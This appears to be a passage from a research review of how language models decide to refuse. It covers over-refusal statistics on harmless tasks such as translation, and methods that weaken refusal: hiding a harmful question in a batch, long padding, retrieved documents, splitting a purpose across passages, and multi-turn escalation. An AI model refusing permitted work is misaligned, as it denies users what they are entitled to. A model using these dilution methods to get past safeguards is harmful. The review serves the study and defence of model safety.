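Gemma and GPT-4 Turbo treated the first two texts about the same but produced far more harmful output for the third. Only the mean follows that pattern without extra assumptions. An additive rule can also match it if repeated passages count once and harmless text has a negative weight.

The average rule doesn't explain the effect of variety, since five different passages have about the same mean score as five copies of one passage. An additive rule that ignores repetition would explain it. A maximum rule would too, because the highest score among five different passages is usually higher than the score of one chosen at random. The researchers also added the same four passages in every test, so one very alarming passage could have lowered all the results.

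A simple maximum or average doesn't depend on where the signs of harm appear, but the weights in an additive rule could. A stray harm word had the least effect in the middle of a prompt. However, a drop in harmful output doesn't always mean that a model refused. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo produced less harmful text when the harmful passage was in the middle because they left that passage out of the translation.

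### Harmless tasks that a model refuses

The opposite error is to refuse an ordinary task because the text sounds alarming. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied this in Llama-3.1-8B with twelve tasks and 3,725 prompts. The table shows the rates of what the paper counted as over-refusal for eight of the tasks.

| Task | Prompts | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
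| Translate | 49 | 36.7% |
| Classify the sentiment | 47 | 27.7% |
| List keywords | 645 | 24.0% |
| Reply in a conversation | 186 | 9.1% |
| Draft a message | 186 | 6.5% |
| Continue the text | 186 | 5.9% |
| Label parts of speech | 186 | 1.6% |
| Shuffle the words | 186 | 0.5% |

The model almost never refused to shuffle or label words, which it can do without engaging with the text's meaning. But the risk of the output can't explain the refusals, since a sentiment label is a single word and could hardly help anyone cause harm. The comparison is limited because the number of prompts per task ranges from 47 to 645, so the tasks can't all have used the same texts. For the three tasks that produce new text (the reply, the message and the continuation), the researchers also counted many other refusals as correct, because the output could have repeated something harmful.

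To see where these refusals lie inside the network, Maskey and colleagues also recorded the residual stream at the last token and measured how tightly prompts cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the original set of five tasks, prompts clustered by task most strongly at layer 12, with a score of 0.45. Within a task, refused and answered prompts separated much less, with a peak of 0.17 in a later layer. A wrongly refused translation request thus stays close to other translation requests and doesn't move into a region shared with refused harmful prompts.

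They then compared two directions:

harmful-refusal direction = (mean of refused harmful prompts) − (mean of answered harmless prompts)

over-refusal direction = (mean of refused harmless prompts) − (mean of answered harmless prompts)

At layer 17, the cosine similarity between the harmful-refusal and over-refusal directions was 0.41. The researchers also computed separate directions for each task. In Llama, the best single direction captured 80% of the set for harmful refusals but only 47% of the set for over-refusals. They conclude that harmful refusals share one direction across tasks, while over-refusals occupy a subspace with several dimensions and their direction depends on the task.

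The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is thin. All 48 over-refusals in the original set came from two tasks, translation and sentiment analysis. In the twelve-task set, the similarity between the two directions was 0.67 for Llama and 0.90 for Gemma-3-4B. The gap between 80% and 47% also narrowed, to 79% versus 75% in Qwen2.5-7B and 74% versus 67% in Gemma.

Steering experiments give some support for taking the task into account. Maskey and colleagues compared removing the shared harmful-refusal direction with steering each task separately.

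| Intervention | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 55% |
| Shared direction removed | 20% | 25% |
| Steering by task | 30% | 0% |

After the shared direction was removed, the model refused harmless tasks slightly more often than harmful prompts. Steering by task ended over-refusal but also cut correct refusals by more than half. Joad and colleagues had found nearly the same trade-off along all their directions, but those directions represented kinds of refusal regardless of the task.

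### How both errors can occur

The two studies partly disagree about what counts as an error. Chu and colleagues hold that a model should stop when it meets harmful material, as a professional translator might, so they count a faithful translation of a dangerous text as a failure. Maskey and colleagues count the same translation as a success, because they treat refusing a harmless task as over-refusal even if the text is harmful.

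Some of the remaining difference could come from the criterion, which is how much evidence of harm a model needs before it refuses. Llama 3 produced little harmful output in the first study, and the closely related Llama 3.1 refused many harmless translations in the second. We would expect both results if these models need little evidence to refuse. Qwen3 seems to need much more evidence when it translates.

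But a different criterion can't explain why Llama 3 translated up to 80% of harmful passages when they appeared among harmless ones. A model that averages harm scores and uses a different threshold for each task could make both errors. Suppose it refuses to translate a text whose mean harm score is above 2. A short, harmless question full of alarming words might score 4, so the model would refuse to translate it. A document with one harmful passage that scores 4 and four harmless ones that score 0 has a mean of 0.8, so the model would translate it. Lowering the threshold below 0.8 would catch the document but cause many more wrong refusals.

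A rule that looks only at cues can't give the same text different outcomes in different tasks. The simplest repair is to give each task t its own threshold in the additive rule:

P(refusal) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ − θₜ)))

In this version, changing the task can make a model refuse more or fewer texts, but the texts stay in the same order from least to most likely to be refused. If the order changes, the task must also alter how much individual cues count. Testing this would require using the same texts in every task and collecting several answers to each prompt.

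Small changes to an instruction can also have large effects. Chu and colleagues asked for posts about a fictional character, either allowing the model to use its own knowledge or restricting it to the supplied text. Restricting GPT-4 Turbo to the text raised its harmful output by 32 points. In another test, they told the models to check the text for harm before translating it. Harmful output fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and was below 5% for the other five models.

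The models could therefore recognise the harm, but they did not reliably act on it when asked to translate. This fits the earlier evidence that networks represent harm and refusal separately. The check may also have made the models more cautious in general. The researchers tried it only on harmful texts, so it is unclear how many harmless texts the models would have refused.

The components a model uses to do a task can compete with refusal. Epifantsev and colleagues had found that models rarely refuse hazardous questions that come with lettered options, and they traced the choice of a letter to particular attention heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the correct letter rose sharply between layers 15 and 18. On questions that the model mostly refused when asked without options, disabling ten of these heads lowered that probability from about 77% to 65% and raised the probability of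 a word that opens a refusal from under 1% to about 5%. Disabling random heads in the same layers changed little. Refusal remained unlikely, so these heads explain only part of the effect.

### One harmful request among several harmless ones

A prompt can also contain several separate requests, only one of them harmful. The model could refuse everything, refuse only the harmful request, or answer everything. In *Safety in Batches?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed one harmful question in a list of harmless ones, usually school maths problems, and observed all three responses. Their main measure, the share of prompts that produced harmful output, doesn't distinguish refusing everything from refusing only the harmful request.

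All six models in the study almost always refused the harmful questions when asked them alone, but often answered them in a list with harmless ones. The harmless questions don't explain the whole difference, because the prompts also contained instructions that discouraged refusing. Comparisons between prompts with the same instructions are more reliable. Harmful output rose as the first few harmless questions were added and then levelled off, and it was lower when the harmful question came near the end of the list.

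The researchers tested whether the model still detected the harm by training two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B, one at the end of the harmful question and one at the end of the whole prompt. The first probe gave a harm probability of 0.91, while the second gave lower probabilities as the list grew.

| Questions in the list | Harm probability at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.67 |
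| 6 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.17 |

This looks like dilution, which would not happen if the model judged the prompt only by its most harmful question. A simple average over all the text doesn't fit well either. When the researchers kept the number of questions at twelve and added unrelated text until the prompt was more than four times as long, Qwen3-8B's harmful output fell slightly, by only a few points. The number of competing requests seems to matter more than the amount of harmless text, at least in prompts of up to 4,000 tokens.

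Kim and colleagues also found that the model attended more to the harmful question in lists that led to harmful output than in lists that did not. They take this as evidence that the harmless questions don't work by distracting attention. But they measured attention while the model was writing the harmful answer, when it would naturally attend to the question it was answering. We can therefore infer little from this result about attention at the boundary tokens, before the answer begins.

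A low harm signal at those tokens also doesn't mean the model will answer every question. It answers them one after another, so it can still refuse when it reaches the harmful one. The first token of the answer may therefore reflect only one of the model's several decisions.

Training may encourage models to answer the harmful question along with the others. Kim and colleagues used four public reward models, which score answers during training, to compare the three responses. As the list of questions grew, refusing only the harmful one outscored answering everything by a smaller margin. Beyond a certain length, answering everything scored higher than refusing everything. One likely reason is that a reward model gives the whole answer a single score, so many helpful parts can outweigh one harmful part.

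Training can reduce the problem. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 500 lists of five questions, using pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. Average harmful output on longer lists fell from 41% to 0.5% on one benchmark. Training only on examples of good answers lowered it to 24%. After the paired training, accuracy on lists of maths problems stayed about the same, so the model had not learned to refuse every list. But that test contained no harmful questions, so it doesn't show that the model would still answer harmless questions when a harmful one is in the same list.

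### Partial answers and safe completions

A model can also answer part of a single request. OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, encourages this by judging the answer instead of classifying the prompt as safe or unsafe. They compare two requests for the same technical calculations about fireworks, one worded neutrally and the other more suspiciously. OpenAI's earlier model o3, trained to comply or refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the specific figures even for the neutral version and offered general safety guidance.

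The training reward is helpfulness multiplied by safety. Helpfulness can be direct (doing what the user asked) or indirect (such as explaining a refusal and suggesting a safer alternative). If a list contains one harmful question, answering everything should earn zero if the safety judge notices the harmful answer. Refusing only the harmful question should earn more than refusing everything.

A simplified example shows how this reward can be highest for an answer between the two extremes. Let d be the amount of detail in an answer, from 0 to 1, and k the danger of the topic. Suppose that helpfulness is d and safety is 1 − kd, but never below 0. The reward is then d(1 − kd), which is highest at d = 1/(2k), or at d = 1 if k is below 0.5. Suppose also that a refusal with a useful alternative always earns 0.2.

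| Danger k | Best amount of detail | Reward for that answer | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 100% | 0.75 | Full answer |
| 0.75 | 67% | 0.33 | Partial answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | Partial answer |
| 2 | 25% | 0.13 | Refusal with an alternative |

As danger rises to 1.25, the best response gradually loses detail, and above that it becomes a refusal. While the answer is still partial, another harm cue could make it less specific even though the refusal rate stays at zero. OpenAI's scores come from trained reward models and written policies, so the real curve will have a different shape.

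Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. They trained two otherwise similar models, one with safe completions and one with refusals. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on the others. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale.

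The remaining unsafe answers also tended to be less severe, an improvement that a count of unsafe answers alone wouldn't show. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were of moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% for o3. The two models differ in more than safety training, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the method.

OpenAI's policy still includes some yes-or-no decisions. The model must refuse when a user clearly states an intent to cause harm, even if the information requested is general enough to be allowed otherwise. One strong cue about intent can therefore override all the other cues, much as it would under a maximum rule.

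Developers can also use a system prompt to ask for partial answers. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested eight kinds of system prompt, including one with instructions to help with the harmless part of a request and decline the rest.

Models already give many partial answers. *RefusalBench* (2026) found nine models that refused fewer than half of its dual-use biology prompts but partly assisted with at least 10% of them. The partial answers ranged from a full procedure with a disclaimer to a harmless related topic, so the label "partial" alone doesn't show how risky an answer is.

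Researchers also disagree about whether partial answers count as refusal or compliance. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) treats a deliberately vague answer as refusal, whereas Li and colleagues treat partial help as compliance. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) avoids the choice by giving every answer that isn't a clear refusal two scores, one for how far it endorses the harmful aim and one for how much it helps carry it out. Plotting the second score against the number or strength of harm cues would give a dose-response curve that includes partial answers.

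## Refusal in long, mostly harmless contexts

If a model averages harm over its whole input, it should refuse a harmful request less often when more harmless text surrounds the request. Harmless passages had roughly this effect in translation tests with texts of about 1,000 tokens. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, so researchers can test the averaging rule over a much wider range of lengths.

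### Harmful instructions with long documents

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) paired 1,543 harmful instructions with web documents on related subjects, averaging 5,424 words. It tested 16 models from 2024 or earlier. Each model answered each case twice, once with the instruction before the document and once with it after, and a case counted as safe only if both answers were safe. The results therefore measure whether answers were safe, not whether models refused.

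| Model | Safe without a document | Safe with a document, in both orders |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.2% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% |

The stricter count causes part of each fall, because a model has two chances to fail with a document and only one without. If Claude 3.5 Haiku were still safe 89.9% of the time in each order, both answers could be safe in as few as 79.8% of cases, so the stricter count could explain nearly all of its fall. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same calculation gives a minimum of 48.4%, far above the measured 13.4%, so the stricter count cannot explain all of its fall.

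To test length separately, Lu and colleagues took 200 cases with documents of more than 8,000 words. They cut each document into 100-word paragraphs, had GPT-4o mini score each paragraph's relevance to the harmful topic, and built shorter versions from the highest-scoring ones. In the Llama 3.1 models, safety declined steadily as the documents got longer. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, it dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then hardly changed.

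Under a plain average, most of the fall in the score should come early. Suppose a 20-word instruction carries all the harm. The table shows how much of its original score remains under a plain average and under a weighted average that counts each word of the instruction 148 times as much as each word outside it, as in the earlier attention example.

| Words of harmless text | Plain average | Weighted average |
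|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 500 | 4% | 86% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 60% |
| 8,000 | 0.2% | 27% |

Llama 3.1's steady decline looks more like the weighted average. The GPT-4o models' early drop looks like the plain average, but a plain average would leave almost no harm signal after 500 words, and GPT-4o still answered safely in 40% of cases with documents about ten times as long.

Lu and colleagues suspect that relevance matters more than length for the GPT-4o models, because the 500-word versions contained the most relevant paragraphs. They tested this by giving each of 400 instructions alone and with three kinds of added text of equal length: random words, a document on a different safety topic, and the instruction's original document. All four models tested were least safe with the original document, while random words and off-topic documents had similar effects. The kind of text made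 less difference in Llama 3.1 than in the GPT-4o models.

The average rule does not explain why a document on the same topic should reduce refusal more than random words do. A document about crime probably contains more harm cues, which should raise the average and make refusal more likely.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

Longer inputs produced less regular results. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested four models as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They gave the agents harmful and harmless tasks padded with up to 200,000 tokens. The table shows the results when the padding was random tokens placed after the task.

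| Model | Refusal of harmful tasks | Score on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% to between 10% and 40% at 200,000 tokens | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly up to 50,000 tokens, then jumped near the model's input limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested on harmless tasks |

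The figure for Grok 4 Fast is a range because the paper is inconsistent. Its abstract gives about 10%, while its results section describes a fall by half. The trend also reversed for GPT-4.1-nano, which refused less often with 800,000 tokens than with 200,000.

Hadeliya and colleagues found that the type and position of the padding also affected the score for completing harmful tasks, which reflects both refusal and ability. GPT-4.1-nano scored highest with unrelated fiction, followed by text on the task's topic, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. Some of those other tasks were harmful, so the last type of padding was not harmless. In both models tested, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance fell more slowly when random tokens came before the task than when they came after it.

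Some refusals came only after the agent had started using its tools. With Grok 4 Fast, these late refusals made up a larger share as the padding grew. One possible reason is that the agent detected the harm only when it reached a particular step.

### Why a rise in refusal contradicts a plain average

Harmless padding, like the blank image, can only lower a plain average. If models refused when that average passed a fixed threshold, padding would lower the refusal rate or leave it unchanged, but GPT-4.1-nano's rate rose from 5% to nearly 40%. GPT-5's stable refusal rate is also hard to explain this way, because 150,000 tokens of padding around a 200-token task would divide the average by about 750.

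However, the extra refusals may have nothing to do with harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of them. Let h be the probability that the model refuses because of harm, and g the probability that it otherwise declines for another reason, such as confusion. Then

refusal rate = h + (1 − h) · g

If padding lowers h from 80% to 20% and raises g from 0% to 75%, the refusal rate stays at 80%. The refusal rate can therefore stay flat or even rise while padding dilutes the harm signal. The results show that a plain average can't fully explain refusal, but they don't rule out dilution.

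In long contexts, newer models can refuse most questions that aren't harmful requests. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested models on questions that rest on false premises. Claude Haiku refused none of them with 2,000 tokens of context and 89.6% with 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 78.8% with 512,000.

### Retrieved documents and missing information

Many products search a document collection and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) gave 11 models 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. Even when the paragraphs were safe, unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 7.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 3.6% to 11.4% in GPT-4o. They rose only from 0.3% to 0.7% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

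A single paragraph was enough to change the models' behaviour, and more paragraphs tended to make them less safe. One paragraph is unlikely to hide the question. An and colleagues suspect that the prompt's instruction to answer from the documents made the task unlike those in safety training. Some models used safe information for a harmful purpose, while others added harmful details from their own knowledge.

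The newer *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) found a different pattern in five small open models. It tested them on 346 harmful questions with no documents, random safe documents, documents on the same topic, or documents that included the answer. The study left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. The table shows how often each model gave the correct harmful answer.

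| Model | No documents | Random safe documents | Same topic, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Random safe documents also led to the fewest unsafe answers in every model. Simple dilution would have had the opposite effect. But Indira Saravanan and Fraser sorted refusals by the reason given and found that more cited missing information when the documents were random. Phi-4, for example, refused one question on ethical grounds without documents, but with random documents it said only that they didn't contain the answer.

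Documents on the same topic clearly increased unsafe answers only in Qwen-2.5-7B. The other models returned to roughly their original rate or below, unlike most of the models An and colleagues tested. The questions may explain part of the difference, since Indira Saravanan and Fraser built theirs around specific facts in Wikipedia that a small model may not know.

### Four explanations for the effect of length

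Long inputs could change whether a model refuses because attention spreads over more tokens, because the model fails to find the request, because training included few refusals of long inputs, or because the model's abilities decline in general. These explanations can overlap, but their simplest forms make different predictions.

| Explanation | Harmful requests carried out | Harmless tasks completed | What should help |
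|---|---|---|---|
| Attention spreads | More | Little change | More attention to the harmful text |
| Request not found | Fewer | Fewer | Moving the request |
| Few long refusals in training | More | Little change | Training on long refusals |
| General loss of ability | Fewer | Fewer | A more capable model |

No study has all the controls needed to separate them.

| Study | Measure | Added text compared | Position varied | Harmless cases tested |
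|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Safe answers | Random, off-topic, same topic | Yes | No |
| Hadeliya and colleagues | Refusal and task score | Random, fiction, same topic, other tasks | Yes | Yes |
| An and colleagues | Unsafe answers | Different numbers of retrieved paragraphs | No | Yes |
| Indira Saravanan and Fraser | Unsafe answers and reasons for refusal | Random, same topic, answer included | No | Yes |

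*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) also keeps the harmful aim fixed while adding as many as 64,000 tokens, but it mainly studies aims that are split into fragments.

The best evidence that spreading attention matters comes from harm detectors, models that label text as safe or unsafe. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 15 of them in *LongGuard* on inputs of about 250 to 32,000 words. As inputs grew, the detection rate fell from 76% to 25% when neutral text surrounded a harmful passage. It fell only from 85% to 68% when copies of the harmful passage filled the input, so most of the loss came from dilution rather than length itself.

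In six of the detectors, Chen and colleagues also measured attention from the last token, where the detector makes its decision. The share going to the harmful passage fell by a factor of 3 to 5 while the text grew 128-fold, a far smaller drop than a plain average would give. Hiding the neutral text raised detection from 48% to 70%. Detection rose by 6.4 points when they multiplied attention to the harmful passage by eight in the 5% of heads that best picked it out, but doing the same in random heads didn't help. Attention therefore contributes to the failure, but the small gain leaves most of the loss unexplained.

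Dilution can also lower a detector's sensitivity (d′) and raise its criterion (c). For LlamaGuard3-8B, one of the detectors, values calculated from the published rates show d′ falling from 1.83 on the shortest inputs to 1.05 on the longest, and c rising from 0.50 to 1.58.

Chat models show a similar weakness when asked to find harm. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) asked Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models to list the harmful sentences in a text. When the researchers added harmless sentences but kept the number of harmful ones fixed, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. The models still listed about the right number of sentences, but often chose the wrong ones.

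When the surrounding text was on the same topic, Chen and colleagues' detectors found slightly more harm, while Lu and colleagues' chat models gave fewer safe answers. The two studies tested different models, but the comparison suggests that related text may make an answer seem more appropriate, or help the model recall what it needs for one, rather than simply hide the harm.

In Lu and colleagues' study, the models must have found the harmful instruction in most of the cases where they gave unsafe answers, since they couldn't have followed it otherwise. They could evidently still use the information about harm, because adding a strong safety reminder to the prompt, without shortening the documents, raised the share of safe cases from 13.4% to 84.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40.4% to 95.2% in GPT-4o. The reminder may also have lowered the threshold for refusing and caused over-refusal, which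 the researchers didn't test. Losing track of the request is a more plausible explanation for agents, since placing the padding before the task helped.

A different dataset, also called *LongSafety*, provides a test of the training explanation. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on its safe answers to requests with long contexts, and other copies on the same questions and answers without those contexts. Both versions also received general long-context training.

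| Model | Original safety score | Short safety examples | Long safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.2 | 50.4 | 54.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 59.1 | 63.7 |

Long examples added 4 to 5 points beyond the short ones, so a lack of long refusals in training seems to be part of the problem. However, the scores come from multiple-choice questions, and lettered options can themselves suppress refusal.

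A general loss of ability explains much of the change in the agents' behavior. GPT-4.1-nano completed far fewer harmless tasks as padding grew, and its score on harmful tasks fell to about a third. Grok 4 Fast refused less, but it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate didn't mean it carried out more harmful ones. Poor ability can also make a model look safe with short inputs. In An and colleagues' study, Gemma-7B gave few unsafe answers, but it also refused 22% of harmless questions when they came with retrieved documents. No other model refused more than 5%.

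## Harmful purposes spread over several passages or turns

Sometimes no single passage states the harmful purpose, and the model has to infer it from several. This differs from padding a prompt with harmless text, which leaves the harmful request in one piece. The maximum rule predicts fewer refusals when the purpose is spread out, while the composition rule predicts no change as long as the model connects the parts.

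### The same purpose, stated or inferred

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) compared harmful requests that were stated outright with ones the model had to infer. They presented each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common benchmark, in four ways. In one version, a passage stated the request. In the others, the model had to infer the purpose from incomplete statements, which were either two that complement each other, three that form a chain, or four that leave out a link the model must supply. The final instruction was the same in every version and mentioned nothing harmful. The researchers tested 15 models with no added text and with enough text from books to fill 16,000 or 64,000 tokens.

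A judge model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how fully it served the original purpose. The safety ratio is the share of answers that scored below 5, so it is not a refusal rate. An answer that contains prohibited material but doesn't fully serve the purpose can score 4 and count as safe. An answer can also count as safe because the model misunderstood the statements.

| Context | Stated outright | Two statements | Three statements | Four statements |
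|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added text | 100% | 60% | 54% | 52% |
| 16,000 tokens | 96% | 46% | 43% | 40% |
| 64,000 tokens | 95% | 45% | 41% | 40% |

Across the three inferred versions, the average safety ratio was 55% without added text, 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. The gap between stated and inferred purposes is far too large to be due to chance in which requests the researchers chose. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 40 to 48 percentage points without added text and from 49 to 56 points with added text. Three of the models also showed the gap on all 520 AdvBench requests. But the models differed a lot. At 64,000 tokens, the average for inferred purposes was 6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78% for GPT-5.2.

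Fu and colleagues conclude that longer contexts widen the gap between stated and inferred purposes, which is true in percentage points but not in log-odds. Between the shortest and longest contexts, the log-odds of the safety ratio fell by only about 0.5 for inferred purposes, but by about 4 for stated purposes (from 99.9% to 94.5% before rounding). The 99.9% rests on one or two unsafe answers out of 1,500, so the drop of 4 is very uncertain, and more than half of the unsafe answers at 64,000 tokens came from Gemini 3 Flash alone. Still, these averages don't show that longer contexts reduce safety more when a model has to infer the purpose.

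### Whether the models can connect the statements

A model that failed to find or connect the statements would give a useless answer, which would count as safe. To check how well models could do the task, Fu and colleagues created harmless purposes on similar subjects and split them in the same ways. GPT-oss-20b reconstructed these 95% to 100% of the time at every context length, and Gemini 3 Flash also scored 95% to 100%. Yet GPT-oss-20b's safety ratio for harmful purposes split into four statements fell from 86% to 40% as the context grew.

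The harmless test may have been small, since every published accuracy is a multiple of 5%, as it would be with twenty items. The test shows that the models can do this kind of reconstruction, but not that they identified each harmful purpose. A model could write a useful summary of several related statements without working out what they are for.

More reasoning made the models safer. GPT-oss-120b, a larger model from the same family, has three settings for how much it reasons before it answers. At 64,000 tokens, its average safety ratio for inferred purposes was 12% at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without added text, the figures were 72%, 91% and 92%.

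For GPT-oss-20b at 16,000 tokens, the researchers also sorted the unsafe answers by what the model had written in its reasoning.

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Harm not recognised | Warned, then complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

Most of the improvement came from cases in which the model had not recognised the harm. Even at high effort, the model gave a warning and then complied in one in ten cases. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives an answer, so these labels are only a rough guide to what happened inside the model.

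### Weak cues or a missing judgement

The gap may arise because the model applies the same rule to both versions of the request but has less evidence to add up when the request is split. Suppose refusal follows the additive threshold rule with a threshold of 6, and the stated request scores 10. The model then refuses 98% of the time. If splitting the request removes most of its alarming content and leaves two statements that score 3 each, the sum is 6 and the refusal rate drops to 50%.

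A separate model checked all 300 sets of statements and found that no single statement gave the full request, but 161 sets (53.7%) had at least one statement with a sign of harm. If the tested model adds up weak cues, it should be safer on those sets than on the other 139.

Results from models with extra safety training also give this reading some support. Fu and colleagues tested a small reasoning model and two versions of it with such training, SafePATH and STAR-1.

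| Model | Safety ratio, stated | Safety ratio, inferred | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 72% | 34% | 1.6% |
| With STAR-1 | 100% | 55% | 36.4% |
| With SafePATH | 100% | 82% | 41.2% |

The training made the model safer on both kinds of harmful purpose and much more likely to refuse harmless prompts. A lower refusal threshold would have both effects, but it is probably not the whole explanation. SafePATH is 27 points safer than STAR-1 on inferred purposes, even though the two trained versions refuse harmless prompts about equally often.

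The other reading is that the model works out the purpose, or enough of it to write the answer, but never judges whether the purpose is harmful. The effort results fit this reading better. The simplest additive rule gives the same text the same score however long the model reasons, whereas a judgement that the model often skips should become more common with more reasoning. The many cases of unrecognised harm at low effort also support this reading.

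The experiment can't distinguish between these readings because the number of statements and the kind of inference change together. The average safety ratio falls slightly from two statements to four, perhaps because each statement carries a weaker cue or because the inference is harder. The pattern also varies by model. Without added text, GPT-5.2 was safest with four statements (92%) and least safe with three (76%). A better test would keep the number of statements fixed and change only how they relate.

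### Two harmless facts that conflict

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong et al., 2026) comes close to such a test with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for a client. According to one page, the hot tub is at 40 °C, and according to another, the client is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. The request is legitimate and neither page is alarming, but the booking could hurt the client.

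The benchmark has 150 conflicts of this kind in 600 scenarios. Each scenario has a harmless version in which one fact is different, such as a pool at 32 °C. In another version, the pages stay the same but the user's instruction includes a sentence that states both facts. The server log shows whether the agent confirmed the booking, so the result doesn't depend on a judge model.

| Model | Harmful action, facts on separate pages | Harmful action, facts stated by the user | Harmless twin completed |
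|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no written reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high effort | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, no written reasoning | 78.0% | 7.4% | 99.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high effort | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6.1-sol, low effort | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low effort | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

These results are hard to explain by adding up a score for each page. When Zhou and colleagues showed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash only the page about the person or only the page about the item, its judgement of whether to proceed was on average the same for the harmful version and the twin. The two page scores would therefore add up to the same total for both versions. But with written reasoning, the model completed 98% of the twins and only 52% of the harmful bookings. The relation between the facts must have stopped it, which fits the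 composition rule, though it missed or ignored the relation about half the time.

The kind of inference also matters, even when the number of facts is roughly constant. Zhou and colleagues found that, without written reasoning, models carried out 63% of the harmful actions when the conflict needed a simple look-up, 80% when it needed arithmetic, and 89% when the agent had to track which version of a record was current. With written reasoning, the rates fell to 33%, 36% and 49%. So at least some of the failure on inferred harm comes from the difficulty of the inference, not from having too few alarming words to add up.

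The two proprietary models in the table did much better, partly because they were more cautious. Claude Opus 5.5 stopped on about a fifth of the harmless twins. Extra caution doesn't seem to explain all of the difference, though. The best open-weight configuration, a later build of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, carried out 17.5% of the harmful actions and completed 93% of the twins, a sensitivity (d′) of about 2.4. If it kept that sensitivity but completed only as many twins as Claude Opus 5.5, it would still carry out about 5% of the harmful actions, while Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none.

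### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A harmful purpose can also emerge over several messages, with the model's own answers in between. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2026), in *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions*, compared conversations in which a single message contained the whole of a harmful aim with ones in which a simulated user worked towards the same aim over several turns, using 132 aims. The harm score is the share of conversations in which the model produced something harmful.

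A longer conversation gives the model more chances to fail. The malicious plans in the benchmark have 4.2 steps on average. If every turn carried the same independent risk p as the single message, the harm score would be

1 − (1 − p)^4.2

The last column of the table shows this value.

| Model | One message | Several turns | Expected from extra chances alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% | 86.36% | 35% |
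| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% | 42.42% | 3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 14.39% | 0% |

Extra chances explain only part of the rise for Llama and almost none of it for the other two models. A more likely cause is that each message asks for only part of the harmful goal, so a model that evaluates the latest message alone is evaluating a milder request.

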